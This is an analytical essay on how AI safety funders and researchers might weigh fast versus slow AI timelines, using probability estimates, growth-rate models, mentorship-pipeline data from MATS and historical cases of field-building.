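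Some projects clearly suit particular dates. Detailed plans for using today's safety techniques are most valuable if the date is 2027. Supporting candidates for junior political office makes more sense for 2035 or 2045, because they need time to rise. Building up AI safety research in China also makes more sense for the later dates, because it would take years, and it matters most if China ends up leading in AI.

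### Two ways to improve the future

Forethought separates lowering the risk of an AI takeover from improving the future if no takeover happens. The second kind of work includes preventing people from using AI to stage a coup and helping societies reason well.

Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover and K the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale where a future after takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. The expected value of the future is P × K. If some work raises P₀ to P₁ and K₀ to K₁, then

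gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

Suppose the work raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 80% to 82%, and the value of the future from 0.20 to 0.21. The lower risk contributes 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, and the better future contributes 0.82 × 0.01 = 0.0082.

Each contribution is a product because the value of each kind of work depends on the other problem going well. Preventing an AI takeover achieves little if a dictator then rules forever, and work to prevent that dictatorship achieves nothing if AI takes over anyway. A funder who considers only where money reduces risk most leaves out K₀, which may differ between fast and slow worlds.

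### Estimating what the future is worth

To estimate K₀, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all the expected value lies in reaching a near-best future. They then multiply four probabilities, each of which takes for granted that society has avoided takeover and every problem in the rows above:

| Probability of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
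|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

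Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. Values are good enough if the people who hold them would arrive at the right ones through careful reflection. The last row covers societies that fix their values too early, fall for harmful ideas or can't strike good bargains between people who want different things.

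A fifth probability, of reaching a near-best future once all this has gone well, is set to 1 because neither writer had a strong view on how it changes with the date. The products are therefore useful for comparing dates but aren't forecasts. MacAskill's products are about a quarter of Taylor's, mostly because he is much more pessimistic about values, but this hardly affects how the dates compare.

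The note gives Taylor's 2045 product as 0.14, but the four figures multiply to 0.157. Correcting this lowers the ratio of 2035 to 2045 from 1.93 to 1.75. MacAskill's ratio is 1.62. A future without takeover is worth more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, by a factor of 1.31 on Taylor's figures and 1.56 on MacAskill's.

Taylor's first row shows how a peak can arise. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive advantage in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and the United States 85%, 55% and 35%. A Chinese advantage leads to extreme concentration of power about half the time. For an American advantage, the chance is 22% in 2027 but only 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045, because a slower takeoff makes a coup harder. The total risk in 2027 is therefore 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%. The risk falls by 2035 as American coups become less likely, then rises by 2045 as China becomes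 more likely to win.

However, this row contributes little to the advantage of 2035 over 2027. Together, the first two rows raise the value of the future by 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's, while the last two together raise it by 25% and 47%. Taylor calls the numbers in the last two rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last row.

### Why workers and funders get different advice

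On these estimates, lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.6 points in the 2027 scenario. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to lower risk by that much more in the 2027 scenario, and so should concentrate on short timelines. They doubt that funders can, and recommend that funders focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

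If AI progress is fast, AI safety will probably be short of people rather than money. Forethought expects the safety community to be fairly rich in the 2027 scenario, thanks to its investments in AI companies, but unable to spend most of its wealth well. Another researcher who already understands the problem would then be very useful, while another $100 million might mostly raise salaries, even if far too little safety work were being done.

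This applies most strongly to funders with billions. A smaller foundation may still know good researchers the large funders have overlooked, and its money could do a lot of good in the time left.

Money might also buy AI labour. If takeoff is slow, there could be a long period in which funders can hire AIs that can do research about as well as humans and that people still control. A funder could run as many equally skilled copies as it could afford, without years of recruitment and training. In the 2027 scenario, this period might be too short to use. But METR's November findings about Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up research, so money may be able to buy some of this labour even if progress is fast. If progress is slow, funders would be bidding against AI companies and governments for computing power.

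The note tentatively recommends that work on improving a future without takeover focus on timelines of ten years or more. Society is more likely to avoid takeover if it has longer to prepare, so improvements to what comes afterwards are less likely to be wasted. MacAskill and Taylor can't tell whether longer timelines also make those improvements easier to achieve. People will understand the problems better by then, but today's safety community will probably have less influence over the leading AI projects.

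How much the higher chance of survival matters depends on how dangerous AI is. If takeover risk is 5% in a fast world and 2% in a slow one, the chance of survival rises from 95% to 98%, which makes this work only 3% more valuable. If the risks are 80% and 40%, the chance of survival rises from 20% to 60%, which makes the work three times as valuable. Pessimists should therefore give this part of the argument far more weight than optimists should.

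### Would China gain from a longer wait?

One reader complained that the note barely explained why the United States should be expected to lose its lead over time, even though this is a major premise. The note does give some reasons. The current lead depends partly on control of the chip supply chain, which China may learn to do without. A later takeoff is also more likely to depend on chip production, and China may be better at expanding industry quickly.

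Even *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's strong defence of America's position, concedes that China will be in a strong position if AI's rapid self-improvement doesn't begin until the 2030s. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and expects those shares to stay much the same through 2027. But if enforcement of export controls remains mediocre, China might make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement could delay that until the late 2030s.

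In 2026 China is still far behind in computing power. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, write that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia, and they think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Huawei and other Chinese firms have been overtaking Nvidia inside China, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), but that shows who supplies Chinese buyers, not how much computing power they have. The gap in AI models is smaller. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts it at several months or more.

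This is good evidence against a Chinese lead before 2030, but weak evidence about 2045. Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates also differ a lot. Assuming any decisive advantage goes to whoever wins the race, MacAskill's figures imply about a 5%, 15% and 30% chance of a Chinese one at the three dates, roughly half of Taylor's.

If China's chance stays at Taylor's 10% throughout and the United States gets the difference, the first row becomes about 88% in 2035 and 90% in 2045. With the lower rows left as they are, the products are 0.300 and 0.188, so 2035 is still well ahead. But both writers had China in mind when they filled in those rows too. If the lower rows keep their 2035 values in 2045, the products are 0.300 and 0.305, and the fall after 2035 disappears. A reader who rejects the China premise should therefore rate very slow worlds more highly, but has no reason to prefer fast ones.

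The assumption about America is just as uncertain. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord says it is very hard to know what state the country will be in by the middle or late 2030s, or whether it will still be an ally of Europe. If the risk that an American advantage ends in a coup stays at 22%, Taylor's estimate for 2027, the first row falls from 76% to 73% and then 67%, and earlier dates look better. In the note, MacAskill also credits Taylor with a point in China's favour, which is that state control over information might protect people from extremely persuasive and harmful ideas after AI surpasses humans.

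### What remains without the value estimates

Before making their estimates, MacAskill and Taylor expected the future to be worth most on longer timelines. Afterwards they wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the highest value on short ones. Taylor's figures support this. If the last two for 2035 were 57% and 50%, the same as for 2027, the advantage of 2035 would shrink from 31% to 4%.

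Even taken at face value, the estimates are little help in deciding whether to bet on fast or slow progress. If the 2035 and 2045 scenarios are equally likely, the average value of a future without takeover across the two is 0.216 on Taylor's figures, compared with 0.210 for 2027. On MacAskill's figures, the average is about 26% higher than the 2027 value. Crowding and lead times can easily make a bigger difference, changing a dollar's value several times over.

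Without the estimates, the advice that experienced workers focus on 2027 gets stronger, since the main reason against it was the higher value of the 2035 future. The advice to people working to improve a future without takeover doesn't change, because it didn't depend on the estimates.

The advice to funders rests on a judgement about how much risk money can remove, and the note gives no numbers for that. A simple model shows that a peak is still possible. Suppose a project takes some years to set up and then does one unit of work a year until AI arrives. Suppose also that each unit is worth less in proportion to everyone's total effort by then, and that yearly effort grows at a steady rate. Counting from the end of 2026, the project does most good if AI arrives in these years:

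| Time to set up | Effort grows 10% a year | Effort grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2035 | 2032 |
| 5 years | 2038 | 2035 |

Earlier arrival is always better if the project needs no time to set up, and later arrival is always better if yearly effort doesn't grow. The middle position therefore depends on both a setup delay and growing competition, but not on any view about China or the value of the future.

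The peak can also be quite flat. With a three-year delay and 10% growth, the project does about 70% as much good if AI arrives in 2045 as at the 2035 peak, and none if AI arrives in 2027. With 25% growth, it does only a quarter as much in 2045 as in 2035. A foundation that accepts the middle position would still want more money if AI is slow than if it arrives next year, at least for projects like this one. How much more depends largely on whether later spending makes early work less valuable.

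## Whether early money adds to later effort or multiplies it

Suppose a foundation spends $1 million on experiments in 2026 and another $1 million on training researchers, some of whom will train others. If total effort on AI safety then grows tenfold, the experiments' share of the work falls to a tenth of what it was. The trainees and their students may grow in number along with the field and keep their share. The field's growth therefore dilutes the money spent on experiments much more than the money spent on training.

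### Two models from 2015

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a model for each case. Both models compare an extra unit of safety work for a world where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years ("soon", or S) with an extra unit for one where it takes 20 to 70 years ("later", or L). Counting from 2015, "soon" ends in 2035, so it includes what we would now call fast worlds and most of the middle ground, while "later" covers slow worlds.

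In the adding model, work done today has no effect on how much other people do afterwards. If v is the value of an extra unit of work, then

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

In the multiplying model, work grows exponentially because existing work attracts more. Someone who raises the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher in every later year. With logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort brings the same progress, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. A dollar then does most for the problem with the least work behind it, where it makes up a larger percentage:

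v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, supplied estimates for each factor.

| Factor | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | The chance that AI comes soon with the chance that it comes later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | How well people can aim today's work at each problem | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
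| r(L)/r(S) | All the relevant work each problem will have received by its deadline | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | The work people had already done on each problem | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the median estimates, the adding model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work for early AI is about three times as valuable as work for later AI. The multiplying model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for later AI is about 1.5 times as valuable as work for early AI. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

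But the 0.22 reflects how unlikely early AI seemed in 2015. To find what a dollar does in a given world, we have to remove it, which leaves 15 for the adding model and 3 for the multiplying one. Both then favour early AI. Combining the two lowest individual estimates gives 0.7 for the adding model, and combining the two highest gives 90. For the multiplying model the range is 1 to 10, so none of the five researchers thought that people had done more work on early AI than on later AI.

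### Work for early AI is no longer so scarce

The 3 comes from a judgement that, by 2015, people had done only a third as much work for early AI as for later AI. It doesn't depend on how long the wait is. Cotton-Barratt suggested that work for early AI was scarce partly because few people want to spend twenty years on a scenario that will probably make them look silly.

Most of the field's work has happened since then. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, lists almost no grants before 2014 and about $764 million by June 2026, three-quarters of it from 2022 onwards. Foundational theory and strategy fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. The dataset covers recent years more thoroughly, which exaggerates the growth. Still, a funder can learn very little about the current balance of work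 from the balance in 2015.

The only estimate of the new balance is a rough guess. *Timelines to what?*, the Multiplier essay, suggests that the field's actual effort may be close to its leverage-weighted shares of 44% before 2029 and 13% after 2036. If cumulative work has the same split, h(L)/h(S) is about 0.3, and the multiplying model favours slow worlds by more than three to one. In his Forethought essay, Ord also gives his impression that people in the field already lean heavily towards early AI.

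However, research on today's models may help in both fast and slow worlds. If all of it counts fully in each, h(L)/h(S) is 1 and the multiplying model gives a tie. The threefold advantage for early AI has therefore probably disappeared, but telling whether slow worlds now have an advantage would require better data.

The adding model's factor of 10 may be too low for the present field. If typical dates for the two scenarios were 10 and 45 years away, the field would need to grow only about 7% a year for total work to be ten times larger by the later date. It has recently grown much faster, although nobody knows whether that will last.

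### Where logarithmic returns come from

The case for logarithmic returns starts from ignorance. Cotton-Barratt imagines a problem that people will solve once they have spent some unknown amount D on it, and not before. If D is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude between x and y, the chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is

chance of success = log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

If D lies between $100 million and $100 billion, each doubling of spending adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success. An extra $10 million adds 0.14 points if total spending is $1 billion, and 0.014 points if it is $10 billion.

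The logarithmic rule fails when people know more about D. For example, they may know of a slow but reliable method that would cost $50 billion, and be unsure only whether something cheaper exists. Much of the probability for D is then at exactly $50 billion. If spending would otherwise stop just short of that, extra money is worth much more than the rule predicts, and spending is likely to get that high only if AI progress is slow.

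Returns can follow the same pattern across a whole field as on a single problem. Each doubling of effort adds roughly the same amount of progress if the field's problems vary enormously in difficulty and the harder ones aren't usually more valuable. But returns may fall more slowly when a field is running out of problems. Cotton-Barratt modelled this in a spreadsheet with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, and people working on all of them at once. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort cut the value of an extra unit by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule. If returns fell that slowly throughout, a tenfold increase in total effort would reduce a dollar's value only about threefold. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9, close to the logarithmic rule. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the slower fall is common, because people tend to find new questions as a field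 grows. This has happened in AI safety, where newer areas include control and tests for dangerous capabilities.

### A race between two growth rates

Most grants fall between adding to later effort and multiplying it. Cotton-Barratt gives no formula for those cases. The following derivation keeps his assumption of logarithmic returns but is not from his papers.

Let T be the number of years until transformative AI. Total effort so far is E, and other people make it grow at a rate g. The effect of a dollar spent now grows at a rate c, because the people it trains train others or because its results make later research more productive. By the deadline:

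1. Total effort has reached E × e^(gT).
2. The dollar has turned into e^(cT) dollars' worth of effort.
3. Each unit of effort is worth an amount proportional to 1 ÷ total effort.

So the value of the early dollar is proportional to

e^(cT) ÷ e^(gT) = e^((c − g)T)

If c is zero, the dollar only adds to later effort. If c equals g, the dollar raises all later effort in proportion, as in the multiplying model. The table sets g at 20% and compares a fast world of 3 years with a slow world of 15 years. Both rates compound continuously, so 20% means growth of about 22% a year.

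| c | Value if T = 3 | Value if T = 15 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55 | 0.05 | Fast world wins, 11 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.22 | Fast world wins, 3.3 to 1 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| 25% | 1.16 | 2.12 | Slow world wins, 1.8 to 1 |

Under this formula, slow worlds are better only if c is greater than g. This condition is hard to meet, because whatever the dollar started has to make up a growing share of the field. If c is 25% and g is 20%, that share doubles in 14 years. A grant that helps found an unusually fast-growing organisation might manage this for a decade or so, but the average grant can't. The average c equals g if existing work causes all of the field's growth, and is lower if some of the growth comes from outside, perhaps because governments become frightened of AI. A funder who expects to do more good in slow worlds therefore has to be better than average at finding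 projects that grow, unless lead times change the result.

But c is probably above zero even for ordinary research. MacAskill and Taylor point out in their Forethought note that direct work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community, which can take up other problems if AI comes later. A realistic c also has to allow for their warning that a movement can fizzle out, lose its money or drift from its original values.

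Uncertainty about the rates shifts the comparison toward slow worlds, just as uncertainty about total funding does. If c is zero and g has an even chance of being 5% or 35%, the fast world's advantage falls from 11:1 to about 2.5:1. If g is 20% and c has an even chance of being 0% or 20%, the advantage is 1.5:1, compared with 3.3:1 if c is certain to be 10%.

### Adding a lead time

The formula treats a dollar as useful from the day someone spends it. Suppose a foundation can choose between quick research, which has no lead time and a c of zero, and a training programme, which achieves nothing for five years but has a c of 15%. A dollar initially buys the same amount of effort in either case, and g is still 20%.

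| Years until transformative AI | Quick research | Training programme |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

The foundation's best option is worth 0.55 in the three-year world, 0.78 in the five-year world and 0.47 in the fifteen-year world, so leverage peaks between the shortest and longest timelines. This peak disappears if a dollar spent on training initially buys less than about 70% as much effort as a dollar spent on quick research, because the foundation then does best in the three-year world. It also disappears if c is above 20%, because the training programme then becomes more valuable the longer AI takes.

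A programme that delivers everything at the five-year mark is artificial. It is more realistic to assume that a project produces one unit of work a year once it is ready, and that each unit then grows in effect at the rate c. With g at 20%, the project is most valuable if AI arrives this long after it is ready:

- 5 years, if c is 0%
- 7 years, if c is 10%
- 9 years, if c is 15%
- no limit, if c is 20% or more

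A project's value therefore peaks at middle timelines only if the project takes time to deliver its work and its compounding rate, c, is below g, the growth rate of other people's effort. Raising c moves that peak towards slower AI progress, while raising g moves it towards faster progress.

### When the field stops growing

No field can grow exponentially for ever. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, considers a movement with a natural maximum size. An early recruit doesn't make that maximum any larger, but does help the movement reach it sooner. The gain is

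(eventual size − current size) × time saved

Suppose a movement has 10,000 people, gains ten a day, and will eventually reach 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring its growth forward by a day, which adds 90,000 person-days of work, or about 25 years for each recruit. If the movement will eventually reach only 20,000, each extra recruit adds less than three years.

A deadline reduces these figures. If transformative AI arrives after three years and the movement is still gaining ten people a day, each extra recruit has added only about three years of work, no more than they did themselves. If progress is slow, the gain can reach the full 25 years. But once the movement reaches its maximum size, the gain stops growing while everyone else keeps working. From then on c is effectively zero, and the early recruit's contribution becomes a smaller share of the total each year.

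Publicity can even do good in a fast world and harm in a slow one. In another of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a controversial campaign brings 300 people into a movement of 10,000 but puts off 1% of everyone who might ever have joined. At the movement's current size, that is a loss of only 100 people, so the campaign seems worthwhile. But if the movement would otherwise have reached a million, it ends up 10,000 people smaller. Over the twenty years after the movement stops growing, the campaign prevents more than twice as much work as it adds.

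Cotton-Barratt added in 2017 that larger movements also spend more of their time on communication and coordination, so twice as many people may do much less than twice as much useful work. Headcounts would then overstate g and make slow worlds look more crowded than they are.

### How to measure the two rates

Measuring g requires adding up everyone's relevant effort each year, including work by people who wouldn't describe themselves as part of the AI safety field. The usual figures cover only parts of this effort. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* reports that effective altruist funding grew 37% a year between 2015 and 2021. The count of effort by timeline that Delaney wants would also replace the old estimate of 3 with a current one.

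Measuring c is harder, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the money. A funder could follow applicants who narrowly won training grants and those who narrowly missed them, counting the safety researchers in each group and the people they had brought into the field. Suppose the winners' group is ahead by 20 researchers after three years. If the lead is 33 after eight years, c is about 10%. If the lead is still 20, c is zero, and if it has shrunk to 12, c is about −10%. The funder would also need to check that the winners' recruits hadn't left other safety projects.

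Historical grant totals are a poor way to tell whether early money multiplies later effort. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, but its count of papers on the subject rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Dividing the papers by the dollars would make those grants look extraordinarily productive, even though companies and universities paid for much of the research from other budgets.

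A funder also has to decide which later work counts as safety effort. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, went from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Safety researchers helped develop the method, but it spread because it became a standard way to build AI products. Early work on the method had a very large c if all those papers count, but c could be far smaller if only the papers that made AI safer count. Someone would have to read the papers to find out how much smaller.

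## How long it takes to build a research field

The effect of money spent on training researchers grows only as fast as one generation can train the next. That speed largely determines c, the rate at which an early dollar's effect compounds. It also determines how many generations of researchers there will be before transformative AI arrives.

### From a grant to a research leader

MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, is one of the best-documented routes into AI safety. For its autumn programme, MATS (2026) closed applications on June 7 and planned to start on September 28, almost four months later. The fellowship lasts ten weeks. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, promising fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied got one. Someone who applied to the programme in June 2026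 and later got an extension could therefore finish between June and December 2027.

Many fellows have published something by that stage. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 36% of respondents from the latest cohort reported a publication, compared with 73% of those from the previous cohort. Successful alumni are more likely to answer such surveys, so the true figures are probably lower.

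In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which was in summer 2023. Fewer than half replied. Of the 72 who did, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

Learning to lead other researchers takes longer, and there is much less evidence about how long. John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They told him that three months is often too short to tell who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision. The fastest MATS alumni take about two years to start leading others. MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22, and by 2023 one alumnus, Marius Hobbhahn, was running Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. MATS reports that about 10% of those who finished before 2025 have co-founded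 a safety or security start-up. But its published results mostly cover jobs, papers and new organisations, with little about how many alumni now mentor others. A reasonable guess is that those who become mentors take three to five years from application. A doctorate alone usually takes four to six years.

If AI progress is fast, a training grant made today produces junior researchers but hardly any leaders. If progress is slower and fifteen years remain, a four-year training cycle leaves time for three generations of researchers.

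Starting a new programme adds more years. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, recalls in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that about five people took part in the programme's pilot. Two years later, MATS had 63 fellows in one cohort, and it planned for 120 in summer 2026.

### When mentors set the pace

AI safety has many applicants. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 programme. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the field in 2025. Yet few organisations seem ready to hire beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) looked at 69 openings at eight organisations in June and found that 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small and leaves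 out jobs that organisations fill privately.

Teichman's interviewees mostly blamed a shortage of senior people who can supervise. Kidd describes managers at AI companies with 10 to 20 people reporting to them, so a candidate has to be good enough to justify the extra management. Money doesn't solve this quickly. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said in August that the organization could raise the money it needed but couldn't find enough people, even with salaries of up to $503,000. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese article about a Business Insider interview, reports that METR has 35 staff.

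Time with experienced mentors is probably scarcer than the number of mentors suggests. MATS had 20 mentors for 63 fellows in the winter of 2023–24 and 100 for 120 fellows in summer 2026. It has therefore added mentors faster than fellows, which is some evidence against a simple shortage of mentors. But a mentor may spend only an hour a week with each fellow, and in the 2024 survey, the mentors who helped least generally had very little time or less experience of mentoring.

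A small model shows how this limits growth. Suppose each mentor takes f fellows a year, a share s of them become mentors L years later, and a share q of all mentors leave each year. If the number of mentors grows steadily at the rate c, then L years ago it was smaller by a factor of e^(−cL). So

c + q = f × s × e^(−cL)

The left side is the number of new mentors the field needs each year, per existing mentor, to replace those who leave and grow at rate c. The right side is the number it gets from fellows who started L years ago.

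At the summer 2026 ratio, two programmes a year would give each mentor 2.4 fellows. If 5% of mentors leave each year, the number of mentors grows at these rates:

| Share of fellows who become mentors | L = 2 years | L = 4 years | L = 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| 25% | 29% | 21% | 17% |
| 40% | 39% | 27% | 21% |

In the top row, the share of fellows who become mentors is about the same as the share who have founded organisations. That is probably too low, since many people supervise others without founding anything. If 25% of fellows became mentors after a four-year wait, training would roughly keep up with a field in which other people's effort grows at 20% a year. Training would fall behind if the share were 10%, however short the wait.

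These rates equal c only if the fellows wouldn't have entered the field anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend, so the stipend may have made little difference for them.

In the table's middle case, a funder who helped each mentor take 50% more fellows would raise growth from 21% to 26%. Halving the wait to two years would raise it to 29%. MATS already employs research managers who take some of the work off mentors, and longer funded extensions might help fellows become independent sooner. A funder could also pay experienced scientists to move in from other fields, which adds mentors without waiting for new researchers to gain experience.

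AI may make the shortage worse. Teichman's interviewees expect to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, because AI will do more of that work, and they expect research judgement to become more valuable. Each organisation can sensibly respond by hiring only senior staff. But if they all stop training beginners in 2027, they will have fewer senior people to hire in the early 2030s. This matters only if AI progress is slow enough that senior people are still needed then.

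### How large the field is

The newest headcount of the whole AI safety field is still the one from September 2025, at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in AI safety organisations. About 600 were in technical research, at 68 active organisations, and about 500 were in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, at 45. Since 2022, technical staff had doubled from about 300, or 26% a year, and non-technical staff had grown fivefold from about 100, or 71% a year. The number of technical organisations has grown by about 24% a year since 2010.

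The headcount misses many academics who work on AI safety without using the label, and some Chinese groups. It also includes people at broad research centres who spend much of their time on other subjects. The biggest gap may be at the AI companies, where it includes only about 105 people across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026) roughly estimates the number of full-time safety staff at those companies and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the total as 373 out of more than 11,000 employees, with two or three at xAI. Replacing the 105 with 373 brings the field to nearly 1,400 people, though some of the difference could come from hiring between the two counts or a looser definition of safety work.

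MacAskill and Taylor's range for the effective altruism community's growth, 10% to 25% a year, is well below the safety field's recent 40%. From 1,100 people in 2025, the safety field would grow to about 4,600 by 2040 at 10% a year, and to about 31,000 at 25%. At 40% it would have more than 170,000 people, which is hard to imagine without large government programmes.

Recent growth also looks too fast to have come mainly from fellows training more fellows. Growth of 40% a year is a continuous rate of 34% in the mentor model, and only the most optimistic case in the table exceeds that. The field has probably grown partly by attracting experienced people from elsewhere and partly by giving its managers more people to supervise. Kidd says Anthropic's alignment science team has been tripling each year, which no training programme could match by itself. So c is probably lower than the field's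 growth rate.

### How long older fields took

Muehlhauser (2017) studied the early growth of several fields, especially ones that philanthropists had tried to enlarge. In bioethics, the first major research institute, the Hastings Center, opened in 1969, and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics followed in 1971 with money from the Kennedy family's foundation. By 1974, Congress had created a national commission on research with human subjects. It acted so quickly partly because the public had learned in 1972 that government doctors in Tuskegee had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Steady demand for bioethicists took longer to develop. The main body that accredits American hospitals did not require them to have a process for handling ethical problems until the early 1990s, more than twenty years after the first institute opened.

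Molecular biology took about as long, roughly a quarter of a century, to become an established field that no longer depended on its first funder. Warren Weaver became head of natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932 and began paying physicists and chemists to work on biological problems. He named the field in 1938. James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, and the *Journal of Molecular Biology* appeared in 1959. By then the American government was paying for much of the research. The field took this long even though the foundation had saved time by recruiting trained scientists.

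Both cases suggest that a new field started in 2026 would probably still need philanthropic support when transformative AI arrived, even in many scenarios where AI progress is slow. But it could be useful long before then, as bioethics was after five years. Funders have also been making substantial AI safety grants for about a decade, so new money can expand an existing field or start specialities within it, which should take less time than building a new one.

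A field can also fail to grow despite funding. The John A. Hartford Foundation has supported geriatrics, the branch of medicine that treats older people, since the early 1980s. The number of certified geriatricians in the United States fell from about 10,000 in 2000 to about 7,400 in 2022, while the number of older Americans rose. Few young doctors entered a specialty that paid less than most others. AI safety is in a much better position, with far more applicants than places and some very high salaries.

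Historians seldom study fields that failed early, so a list of famous successes makes field-building look faster and more reliable than it is. Muehlhauser's cases include two that never won scientific acceptance: cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, and molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build machines that assemble things atom by atom. Advocates of both sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and spoke dismissively of the scientists closest to their subject. Cryobiologists and chemists responded by excluding them, which deprived both fields of the researchers and grants they most needed. Decades after the first people were frozen in the 1960s, the cryonics community still had only about 1,800 members. AI safety has mostly avoided such exclusion, since the leading machine-learning conferences now accept hundreds of its papers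 each year.

### What could stop the growth

The growth rate of AI safety conference papers is already falling. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 at the conferences it covers, a 3.6-fold rise followed by a 2.2-fold rise. Safety made up 6.4% of accepted papers in 2025. Four more doublings would take that share past 100%, so growth on this measure has to slow within a few years, even if the field goes on improving in other ways. As growth levels off, c falls, eventually to about zero.

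Value drift also lowers c, because trainees who stop caring about the original problem don't train others to work on it. In winter 2023–24, mentors at MATS rated the median fellow 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk, and gave 85% of fellows at least 6. A score of 5 meant someone who might switch to other work if safety became too inconvenient. These scores are reassuring, but they come from the start of people's careers. If one in five future mentors in each generation drifts away, c falls from 21% to 18% in the mentor model's middle case, and after fifteen years the field is about a third smaller than it would have been without drift.

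People can also leave to work on making AI more capable, and AI companies have many more of those jobs than safety jobs. In the 2024 survey, only one of the 72 respondents was doing so, though MATS later learned of two more people from the same cohorts. If a fifth of the roughly 85 people who didn't reply had also moved, the true share would be around 11%. MATS has more recently reported that about 80% of all alumni work directly on AI safety or security, so about 20% do something else. Departures lower c because some of the people who leave would have become mentors. If 10% of mentors left each year instead of 5%, c would fall from 21% to 19%. If a researcher returns after three years at an AI company, the benefit of their training is only delayed, and they may bring back useful skills. A researcher who stays there might speed up AI progress, and then the training grant could do harm.

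Discredit is the hardest of these to predict. In his Forethought essay, Ord warns that most people treat a forecast year as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because many people heard of the *AI 2027* scenario and much of the press reported it as a firm prediction. If students and donors lose interest for three years and then return, the main effect is delay. A field that would have grown at 21% a year is about half as large at any later date as it would have been, but its growth rate recovers. If senior researchers also leave, the field loses the people who would have trained the next generation, and c could stay low for many years.

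However, a loss of reputation would also discourage other funders, and might lower g, the growth rate of everyone else's effort, by more than it lowered c. If a foundation kept paying a small group of mentors through those years, its early money could then be worth more in the slow world.

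## Whether safety research needs years as well as money

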